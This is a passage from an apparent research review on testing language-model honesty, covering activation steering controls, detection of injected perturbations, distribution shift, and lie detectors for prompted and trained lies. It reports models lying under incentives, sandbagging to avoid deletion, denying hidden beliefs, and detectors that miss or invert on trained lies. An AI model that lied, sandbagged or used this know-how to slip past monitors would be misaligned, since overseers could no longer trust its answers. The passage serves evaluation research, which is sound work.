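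Vectors for unrelated concepts make a stricter comparison than random ones, since models seem to damp disturbances that don't correspond to any concept. If a vector for "bread" produced 75 candidate lies where the dishonesty vector produced 80, most of the apparent excess of 30 over random vectors would come from pushing along any meaningful direction. The evaluator should also match the norms separately at every strength tested, because a vector's effect can change with its strength, as Hewitt showed.

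None of these comparisons fully rules out answer forcing, because an optimised attack that dictates answers will easily beat a random vector. The evaluator can address this by finding one push using half of the 1,000 questions and counting candidate lies only in the other half, since the push can't have stored answers to questions that the search never used. Half of the false answers should again be "Yes" and half "No".

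### When reports and behaviour come apart

The neutral belief question also relies on the assumption that a model's answer about itself, or about what it knows, reflects whatever drives its other answers. Kocielnik and colleagues tested a similar assumption about risk-taking by checking whether a push that changes a model's stated preference for risk also changes how much risk it takes.

The researchers used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling games from psychology, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to take specific risks. They applied each vector at the same layers and strength in the games and the questionnaires, and ran the two in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other.

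The vectors came from four kinds of source. The table gives the median effect of each kind in standard deviations of the random-vector effect, and the threshold is 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (specific risks) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
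| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions and personality profiles made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. They passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests and in none of the 40 behaviour tests. Vectors built from the models' own choices made them take more risks without making them describe themselves as risk-takers. Only the instructions seemed to change both, and most of their effect on behaviour came from the shortcuts described above. Stronger pushes didn't change this pattern.

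Kocielnik and colleagues then combined one vector that moved behaviour with another that moved self-report. When both pointed the same way, reports and behaviour agreed in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the share of cases in which the model reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one rose from 8.5% to 77.4%.

A model in that state calls itself cautious but gambles heavily. The researchers produced this contradiction by adding two almost unrelated vectors. It looks like a lie, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model meant to mislead anyone. A perturbed model's statement could contradict its neutral answer in the same way, if the perturbation happens to change one and not the other. This is a reason to call the 80 answers in the worked example candidate lies.

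The study is limited as evidence about honesty because it measured attitudes to risk, which have no true answer to hide. It also read every response from the probabilities of the answer options, so it might have missed damage that would show in written text. In a test of honesty, the neutral and main questions are more alike than the study's personality questionnaire and card game, so they may be harder to separate. An evaluator can check this by recording how far the push moves the answer to each question, instead of reporting only whether the answers disagree.

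### Can a prompt produce the same state?

Even a carefully controlled result is open to the objection that no prompt could put the model into the perturbed state.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives this objection a mathematical form. It considers the function that maps a prompt to the activation the model computes for it at some layer. This function would be surjective if prompts could produce every point in the activation space. They cannot, because only finitely many prompts fit into the model's context window, while the activation space is continuous. The paper proves that steering almost surely moves the activation to a point that no prompt can produce.

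Take two prompts with activations r and r′, and add a steering vector v to the first. The squared distance between the steered activation and the other prompt's activation is

g = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖².

The second prompt reproduces the steered state only if g = 0. The proof relies on g being a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in it. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one example where g isn't zero, and they construct one. Earlier work on such models showed that a finite amount of training preserves the property.

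The proof covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors built from at least two examples on each side. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered activation match another prompt's activation at one token, but the two activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it is weaker than it sounds. Pushing an activation by a billionth of its length would also produce a state that no prompt can reach, but no user could notice the difference. Safety depends on whether some prompt comes close enough to the steered state to produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work, along with the effects of rounding a model's numbers.

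Their experiments offer some evidence on how close steered activations are to those that a prompt can produce. They steered three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using a refusal vector and a vector for an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They then used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered every prompt from the unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token each time because no token produced activations close enough to match. When the researchers made it choose the nearest token at each position, it usually rebuilt the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

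SipIt is limited to prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones, with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector break refusals in different ways. That may be right, but any long text placed before a request changes the activations that follow it, so the total distance could grow even if the examples also moved the activations along the refusal direction. Measuring movement along that direction would be a better test.

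The most practical evidence comes from comparing steering with a simple attack that forces the model to begin its answer with "Here". On 572 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, the "Here" attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and steering 99.0%. Against a version with latent adversarial training, the "Here" attack never succeeded, but steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time. So a model can fail under steering while resisting at least one attack that works well on other models, though another prompt might still have broken this version's refusals.

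Developers of latent adversarial training consider it an advantage that perturbations can put a model in states that no known prompt produces, because an undiscovered prompt might produce similar ones.

Both positions can be right, because relying on a state that never occurs in use is a less serious mistake in training than in measurement. A developer who trains a model to stay truthful in such a state wastes some effort and perhaps makes the model a little more stubborn. An evaluator who counts lies in that state as evidence of how the model behaves in use reaches a false conclusion. A large number of candidate lies under steering is therefore a good reason to search for prompts with the same effect, but it is poor evidence of how often users will encounter a lie.

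### Can a model tell that someone is perturbing it?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can notice a perturbation, which evaluators usually assume they can't do. Lindsey added vectors for known concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes did, and sometimes named the concept, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

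Training can make models far more reliable at detecting and identifying added vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts to report whether someone had added a vector and what it represented. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there was none. Before fine-tuning, detection rates ranged from 0% to 8.1%.

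The fine-tuned models had learned to recognise certain directions rather than disturbance in general. Gemma 2 9B detected between 64% and 96% of vectors from other methods that closely resembled the training vectors, fewer than 10% of those that didn't resemble them, and none of the random directions. Detection also rose with strength, from almost nothing below a strength of 1 to more than 90% of vectors at a strength of 2.

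Models can recognise random noise without fine-tuning if the question is easier. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues showed four models two sentences and disturbed the models' activations on one of the sentences. They either added noise or used dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, all four models reached at least about 80% accuracy at some strength of disturbance, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

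The disturbance might have drawn the model toward that sentence whatever the question. To rule this out, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy comprehension questions under the same conditions, such as which sentence was about animals. They looked for strengths at which the model began to locate the disturbance while still getting at least 95% of these questions right. For Qwen3 32B, this range ran from a noise level of 0.09 to 0.24. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ran only from 0.01 to 0.011, so noise slightly above the level at which Llama began to locate it was enough to push accuracy on the easy questions below 95%.

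Whether this amounts to introspection is a separate question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) point out that every altered trial in Lindsey's experiment was also unusual, so a model could do well by noticing that something was odd. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from altered activations.

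A simpler possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to say "Yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* describes a test that compares the shift toward "Yes" on the question about injected thoughts with the shift on unrelated factual questions. The paper concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

In December, Shiller reviewed a year of such experiments and repeated several of them on a wide range of models (*LLM Introspection*, 2026). Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. The most plausible candidates for introspection are private companies' models, which outsiders can't test in this way, so Shiller thinks researchers with access need to show that those models are different.

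### What detection would do to an honesty test

An honesty test can go wrong even if the model doesn't introspect, because detecting that something is odd may be enough to change its answers. The model might infer that it is being tested and answer more carefully than it would for a user, so that the evaluator overestimates its honesty. It might also hedge, or remark on the interference instead of answering, which would lower the count of lies. In a fuzzing test, a sandbagging model might stop underperforming because it detected the noise, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the noise had disrupted the concealment.

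There is little sign so far that models use detection to protect their answers. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's PopQA test, the versions trained to detect steering gave the targeted wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. The researchers suggest that the signal the model uses to report a vector doesn't feed back into the computation to cancel the vector's effect. The training also damaged Gemma, which showed the largest increase. Its score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, so part of that increase may have nothing to do with detection. The researchers didn't train any model to act on what it detected, and a model that learned to do so might behave differently.

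Detection is also a problem for the random-vector comparison. The fine-tuned models detected concept vectors but not random ones. If such a model changed its answers whenever it detected interference, the dishonesty vector would change answers that random vectors of equal norm did not, and all 30 excess lies in the worked example could result from detection.

An evaluator can check whether candidate lies result from the model detecting the perturbation by asking it, in a separate conversation under the same perturbation, whether it notices anything unusual. Asking in the same conversation could itself alert the model. If candidate lies appear at strengths too low for the model to report anything, detection becomes a less likely explanation. It remains possible, because a model may notice interference without reporting it, and chat models often deny having mental states at all. A stronger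 check is to add a vector for an irrelevant concept, chosen so that the model detects it about as often as the dishonesty vector. If the irrelevant vector produces just as many candidate lies, the results from the dishonesty vector show nothing specific about honesty.

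## Truthfulness when wording, context or incentives change

Users misspell questions, paste in documents and give a model reasons to please somebody. A test of the model's internals helps them only if it predicts the answers they will get in these conditions. Researchers call it distribution shift when the conditions in which people use a model differ from those in which developers trained or tested it.

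Four kinds of shift matter for truthfulness. A model may give a false answer because it has lost access to the fact, because the prompt has changed what it believes, or because it is lying. Each kind of shift makes some of these explanations more likely than others.

| Shift | What changes | Example | Likeliest reason for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | How the question is put | "Can coughing efectively stop a heart atack?" | The model can't find the fact |
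| Framing | What the surrounding text treats as true | A hundred invented remedies come before the question | The model knows the fact only weakly, or has changed its standard for "true" |
| Context | What the prompt claims about the answer | Five other AI systems say that coughing works | The model has changed its belief |
| Incentive | What the model gains by a false answer | A client sells a course on coughing | The model is lying |

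### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether a model's activations still separate true statements from false ones when the text looks unfamiliar. They used ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and four sets of statements, including ones built from TruthfulQA and MMLU. For each model and set, they did the following:

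1. Rewrite every statement in the same way, for example with one to five typos, stray punctuation marks, a negation, the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or a machine translation into French or Spanish.
2. Run the model on the rewritten statements and store the activation of each one's last token.
3. Train a new probe on these activations to tell true from false, and measure its AUROC on statements held back from training.
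4. Measure how unfamiliar the rewritten text is to the model.
5. Repeat this for every kind of rewrite, and fit a straight line to show how the AUROC changes as the text becomes less familiar.

The measure of unfamiliarity is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(u_i | u_<i)),

where N is the number of tokens and p(u_i | u_<i) is the probability the model gives to each token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

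The main result is β, the slope of the fitted line. A slope of zero would mean that unfamiliar wording makes no difference, and a negative slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as the wording becomes less familiar. On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The slope was about −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a nonlinear one, although these two figures are swapped in the paper's tables. It was −0.64 when Haller and colleagues asked the model directly whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. The model's own answers therefore got worse faster than the information in its activations did.

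The size of these effects is hard to judge. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but if they had standardised both variables, each slope would equal a correlation and lie between −1 and 1. Some published slopes are far outside that range, including one of −5.30. We therefore can't convert a slope of −0.43 into a loss of AUROC without knowing the scale.

Comparisons between models are also doubtful, because each slope depends on the model's perplexity. If perplexity was not rescaled, a model whose perplexity rises more with typos will have a flatter slope for the same loss of AUROC. This might explain part of the range from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B with the nonlinear probe. The evidence that larger models are more fragile is weak, because the 70B model had a flatter slope than the 8B model when asked directly (−0.37 against −0.64).

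The experiment tests knowledge rather than honesty, because the labels mark whether a statement is true and a typo gives the model no reason to lie. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of rewrite, so they can rule out the simplest technical explanation, that a probe trained on clean text doesn't work on messy text. But some rewrites may remove information from the text. A typo can turn the name of one city into the name of another, and then no reader could recover the original statement.

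Two of the rewrites behaved differently from the rest. Translation hardly raised the perplexity but lowered the AUROC considerably, so familiar-looking text does not guarantee stable knowledge. Negation made the model's direct verdicts worse but left the probes' AUROC unchanged, which means the activations still separated true from false. Confusion over the word "not" is a more likely explanation for the worse verdicts than lying, though an evaluator relying on a probe might mistake them for lies.

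Testing a model on a fact in its standard wording does little to help predict how the model will handle that fact in another wording. Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The nonlinear probe's slope was −0.67 for these questions and −0.53 for the full set. AUROC started higher for the correctly answered questions, so it had more room to fall, but there is no sign that the model's knowledge of these facts was more robust.

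### Invented facts before the question

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) kept the question's wording the same and changed what the surrounding text treated as true. Its framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), uses statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others are about things a program invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." A model has probably read about Bikini Bottom during training, but not about Norminsk.

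Dies and colleagues first asked 21 models whether each of a set of true statements was true, false or neither. They then put 100 fictional or invented statements in front of the same questions and asked again. The retraction rate is

ρ = |R| / |B|,

where B is the set of true statements that the model accepted at first and R is the set of those it no longer accepted. They also counted expansions, which are true statements that the model accepted only the second time, but these were generally less common. The table gives the median retraction rate across the models for two of the three subjects.

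| Statements before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of real names and words | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those in fiction | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| From fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| From fiction, and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Unfamiliar content disrupted models' judgments more than familiar content did. After reading about a hundred invented places, a typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities it had previously accepted. The difference was less clear for statements about which drugs treat which diseases, the third subject. Shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements gave similar patterns.

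A model counts as retracting if it switches from "true" to either "false" or "neither true nor false", so a retraction is not necessarily a false answer. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, "neither" may be a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants. An honesty test would have to count the two replies separately, since only "false" commits the model to a falsehood.

The statements that models retracted suggest weak knowledge rather than dishonesty, and nothing in the prompts rewarded a wrong answer. Many of the statements were obscure or ambiguous, such as one placing Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio, but not of Lima, Peru. Rare concepts were a recurring theme for 15 of the 21 models.

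Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the test on activations, in which the retraction rate stayed below 0.08. They retrained a probe with the invented statements labelled as true, and the language model never read those statements before the question. The low rate shows that a probe can learn the new labels without changing many of its earlier classifications, but not whether a model still represents a fact as true when its answers retract it. To find that out, a researcher would have to read a probe while the hundred statements are in the prompt, much as Ghosh did with personas.

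### Misleading peers and documents

A prompt can also include claims about the answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then showed the model a conversation in which other AI systems all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

The paper's abstract calls this interference "mild", which seems the wrong word for a unanimous group of wrong peers. The drop in accuracy also depends on the set-up. In a later test with only wrong peers, the same model was still 62% accurate on one group of facts and 81% on another. A single peer who gave the right answer made the model noticeably more accurate. Even so, perfect agreement between repeated answers is poor evidence that a model will keep giving the right answer under pressure. A hallucination detector that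 flags disagreement between ordinary samples would have passed all 995 answers.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a fact is more stable when the model also knows the facts around it. For each of 2,000 questions, they wrote about eight neighbour questions on average. These ask about an attribute of the correct answer, something that follows from it, or how it differs from similar candidates. The neighbour-consistency score (NCB) is

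S = p · (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_m)^(1/m),

where p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p_1 to p_m are the corresponding shares for the m neighbours. The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' shares.

Suppose a model always answers the main question and six of its eight neighbours correctly, and gets each of the other two right half the time. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5)^(1/8), or about 0.84. If the model never gets one neighbour right, its score is 0, even if it always answers the other seven correctly. If it got that neighbour right once in ten attempts, it would score about 0.75.

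Xu and colleagues tested whether the score predicts which facts a model still gets right under interference. They took questions that each model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The interference came from either peers or documents, whose sources ranged from friends to academic papers. The table shows accuracy with a single piece of interference. Before it, every group's accuracy was at least 99%.

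| Model | Peers, low score | Peers, high score | Documents, low score | Documents, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

High-scoring facts survived more often than low-scoring ones in every comparison, by 8 to 12 percentage points, but this difference is too small to predict much about any single fact from its score. Under peer pressure, predicting that Qwen3 30B would keep every high-scoring answer and lose every low-scoring one would be right about 56% of the time, compared with about 77% for predicting that it would keep every answer.

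The score may also indirectly measure how well known a fact is. Another language model rated the facts' popularity on a ten-point scale, and the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones. The high-scoring facts were also easier. Comparing equally popular facts would show whether the neighbours add any information beyond popularity.

The score is meant to catch failures such as that of a model asked which queen co-founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii. The model correctly named Queen Emma every time, but said no when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. When Xu and colleagues added a note to the prompt that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Victoria as the co-founder.

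The note about Victoria is true but irrelevant to the question, so it gave the model neither evidence against its answer nor an incentive to change it. The model probably changed its answer because it had poor access to the fact. When several peers state a wrong answer outright, however, their statements look like evidence, and a model that adopts their answer may have honestly changed its belief. MASK excludes such prompts for this reason. Xu and colleagues' results on peers therefore measure how firmly a model holds a belief, and an evaluator can't treat a switch to the wrong answer as a lie.

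The models could sometimes still recall the facts they had got wrong. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B to reconsider, its accuracy on low-scoring facts under peer pressure rose from 70.8% to 83.5%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering was less reliable, and reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy on low-scoring facts from 74.0% to 68.1%.

Training can make a model's newly learned facts more resistant to misleading context. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 32B 100 facts that it had previously got wrong, then trained it to give the same answers when related or unrelated text came before the question. Under peer pressure, its accuracy on these facts was 58.1%, compared with 31.0% for the better of two ordinary training methods. With misleading documents, it was 63.0% compared with 41.6%. The training texts were not meant to mislead, so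 some of the resistance carried over to a kind of context the model had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, as with latent adversarial training, the model may also learn to ignore sound corrections.

### A reason to give a false answer

Changing the incentive is the most direct test of honesty, because it can give a model a reason to deny a fact it has learned. For their work on lie detectors, Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. Some of the settings came from MASK, and as in MASK, they compared neutral answers with answers under pressure. In one setting, they told a chess-playing model in the prompt that its developers would delete it if its rating rose too high.

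How often a model lied depended mainly on the setting. Every model lied more than 76% of the time in the settings that encouraged it to hide an ability, but less than about 32% of the time in those that tempted it to agree with a user. Model size was a poor predictor of lying. Qwen3 235B lied in 20.1% of cases overall, slightly less than a smaller Qwen3 model, but GPT-OSS 120B lied in 41.7%, compared with 25.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. A single honesty rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the incentives.

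These rates depend heavily on what counts as a lie. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the original labels, about 25% changed. Many of the disputed cases involved sycophancy. Adding a user's opinion to a prompt changes some answers at random, so a program that counts every change toward the user's view as sycophancy will include some random changes. Some of the hidden-ability cases are also close to refusals, such as a wrong answer to a question about cracking passwords from a user who wants to read their boss's email.

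A contradiction between the neutral and pressured answers may not be a lie, even when the label is otherwise sound. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model playing a company's press officer might hold different beliefs while it plays the part. A prompt that introduces an incentive usually also supplies a role, a story and some claims about the world, so the evaluator changes the context along with the incentive. To separate the two, the evaluator could keep the role and the story but remove the reward for a false answer. If the model then tells the truth, its earlier answer is much stronger evidence of a lie.

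### Lies from prompts and lies from training

Training can also make a model lie when nothing in the prompt encourages it to. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether detectors that catch prompted lies also catch trained ones. For the prompted lies, they used 64 prompts that encourage lying, 64 that encourage honesty, and trivia questions that the model could answer under a neutral prompt. The trained lies came from their 13 reasoning models, which hide things such as a habit of inventing citations or a belief about the user's gender.

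To check that these models knew what they were denying, Cooney and colleagues examined the chain of thought and tested whether some of the beliefs affected other tasks. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, while denying that it knew the user's gender. In such tasks, the models trained on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those trained on Qwen 3.5 27B.

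Three of the detectors work from the model's activations or output probabilities. The first probes the activations of the answer itself. The second reads the activation where the model replies yes or no to "did you lie?" The third looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after the answer. The table gives medians for the same underlying models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.50.

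| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from the threshold above which a detector calls an answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary answers. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and the two probes had equal AUROC on trained lies. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The probe on the answer therefore still tended to score lies above honest answers, but its threshold was poorly set for the new kind of lie.

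A fourth detector, a language model that reads the chain of thought, did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. It would have much more difficulty catching a model that lied without writing down its reasons.

Whether a model was told to lie or trained to lie can affect how well a detector works. When a prompt tells a model to lie, attention can carry traces of that instruction into the activations of the answer. A detector trained on such examples may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. It would then have nothing to recognise when a model has been trained to lie, because the prompt contains no such instruction.

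Cooney and colleagues checked how much of the fall was due to training. They prompted the original models to hide a belief about the user's gender, as the trained models did. Even here, the probe on the answer and the unrelated questions both had balanced accuracy near chance. The type of lie was at least partly responsible, since denying what one knows about a user differs from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the prompted models, so its weaker results on the trained ones probably come from the training.

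Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B to make lie detectors, and found that their performance also depended on the type of lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in the training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Training on lies in which a model denies having a certain kind of ability helped the detector recognise deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role play.

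A detector can do worse than chance on unfamiliar lies. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, the research group EleutherAI reports that each of the five linear probes it tested gave significantly inverted readings on at least one unfamiliar dataset. An evaluator who used such a probe as an honesty direction in that setting might push the model toward lying while trying to make it more honest.

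Lies that arise in other ways may differ even more from prompted ones. Cooney and colleagues made their 13 models by recording how an ordinary model behaved under a prompt describing the hidden behaviour, then training it to behave that way without the prompt. They expect the resulting lies to somewhat resemble prompted ones. A model that learned to lie because its training happened to reward false answers would never have had such a prompt, and its lies might register differently on a detector.

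## Whether resistance to internal perturbation predicts honesty elsewhere

In a conference talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) proposed, as a hypothesis about safety, that robustness to attacks on a model's activations and weights can predict robustness to harmful prompts that are hard to foresee. Che and colleagues tested this hypothesis, and their study is still the best evidence that a model's response to internal perturbations predicts anything about its response to prompts.

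### What tampering attacks predict

Che and colleagues used eight methods to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model from each training run and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five searched for prompts, and the other six were tampering attacks: perturbing the token embeddings, perturbing the activations at layer 5, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and three kinds of brief fine-tuning. Each attack had to work across many questions, which made answer forcing unlikely. They scored each attack by how much it raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions.

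Three principal components, which are weighted combinations of the eleven scores, accounted for 89% of the variation between models. An evaluator can therefore use a model's resistance to a few attacks to estimate its resistance to the others. The success rates of embedding perturbations, activation perturbations, pruning, and "benign" fine-tuning on unrelated text all correlated with the success rate of prompt attacks.

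Che and colleagues also tried to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work on each model. Using the scores of four other prompt attacks, their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results. When they could also choose tampering attacks, the correlation rose to 0.83. Both figures are for the best set of four attacks, which favours the larger pool because there are only 5 ways to choose four of the remaining prompt attacks, but 330 once tampering attacks are included. On the other hand, the two strongest prompt attacks work in much the same way and had a correlation of 0.88 with each other. Prompt attacks were therefore unusually good at predicting one another, and tampering attacks might add more when the new attack is less familiar.

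A harder test used a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team. The correlations were weaker, and Che and colleagues name only pruning and benign fine-tuning, which both change the model's weights, as still predicting the attack's success. They do not name the activation perturbation, which most resembles the perturbations used in honesty research.

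The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. All of them descend from one model, and 64 come from eight training runs. If the versions from each run behaved almost identically, the study would amount to a comparison of about eight models. Che and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and do not use the p-values for formal tests.

They repeated the experiment with harmful requests on nine versions of the same Llama model, including one that its developer had trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of prompt attacks, although tampering success did correlate with that of Cascade, a multi-turn attack. But a real relationship is easy to miss with only nine models, since even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.66 and 0.66.

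### Why the result may not extend to honesty

In the biology experiments, a model resists an attack by continuing to get questions wrong, which is easy for a damaged model. TAR, the method that best resisted tampering, produced models that struggled to write fluently. Its best version scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original Llama. Che and colleagues gave such models less weight in their analysis. An honest model has to keep giving the right answer under pressure, which damage would usually make harder.

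The experiments also focused on worst-case attacks. Most people who want honest answers are not attacking the model, and they care how often it misleads them in ordinary use. When Che and colleagues predicted the average success of prompt attacks instead of the highest, adding tampering attacks did not consistently improve the predictions.

All eleven attacks also tried to undo the same training, so it isn't surprising that their results were correlated. Typos, misleading peers and incentives can produce false answers in different ways, and a model might be robust to one but not another. Che and colleagues found a similar limit even within biology. They took a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute and removed the part of each model's score that its ordinary biology accuracy could predict. Apart from pruning and benign fine-tuning, the tampering attacks' results correlated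 only weakly with the remainder. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks, and honesty differs from biology questions much more than one biology test differs from another.

An internal test also has to predict better than simply observing the undisturbed model. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, made this comparison for refusals. They attacked 33 models with 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, then checked which faster test best reproduced the resulting ranking of models. Across model families, results from the plain requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with results from the full set of attacks. An optimised perturbation of the embeddings and a prefilled reply both did worse, with neither above 0.90.

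The embedding attack ranked models better than plain requests did only when the researchers used fewer than about 50 requests. Most models complied with under 5% of plain requests, so a short test often recorded no failures and couldn't distinguish the models. Internal perturbations are therefore most useful when the failure is too rare to observe directly. Hopkins and colleagues' results show that lying under pressure is not yet that rare. An internal test will be more useful if future models lie far less often.

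### A precedent from image classification

Image classification researchers have studied a similar question for years. They can easily add noise or blur to a photograph, or search for the most damaging change to its pixels, but they want classifiers that cope with new photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones, using 204 classifiers and 213 test conditions.

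Their main methodological point was that more accurate classifiers do better almost everywhere. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but the first lost much less. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard ones, using classifiers that had no special robustness training. A classifier's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction:

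ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_standard(f)).

For the ordinary classifiers, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected to replicate that test. Effective robustness, meaning accuracy on ImageNetV2 beyond what standard accuracy predicts, had little correlation with robustness on artificial tests. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

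Classifiers trained against adversarial attacks were among the exceptions. They had more effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames, by an average of 6.7 percentage points in one dataset. But the training also made them less accurate overall, and on the hardest frames they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than comparable classifiers without it. Latent adversarial training could similarly reduce how much a model's honesty falls under pressure while making the model less honest to begin with.

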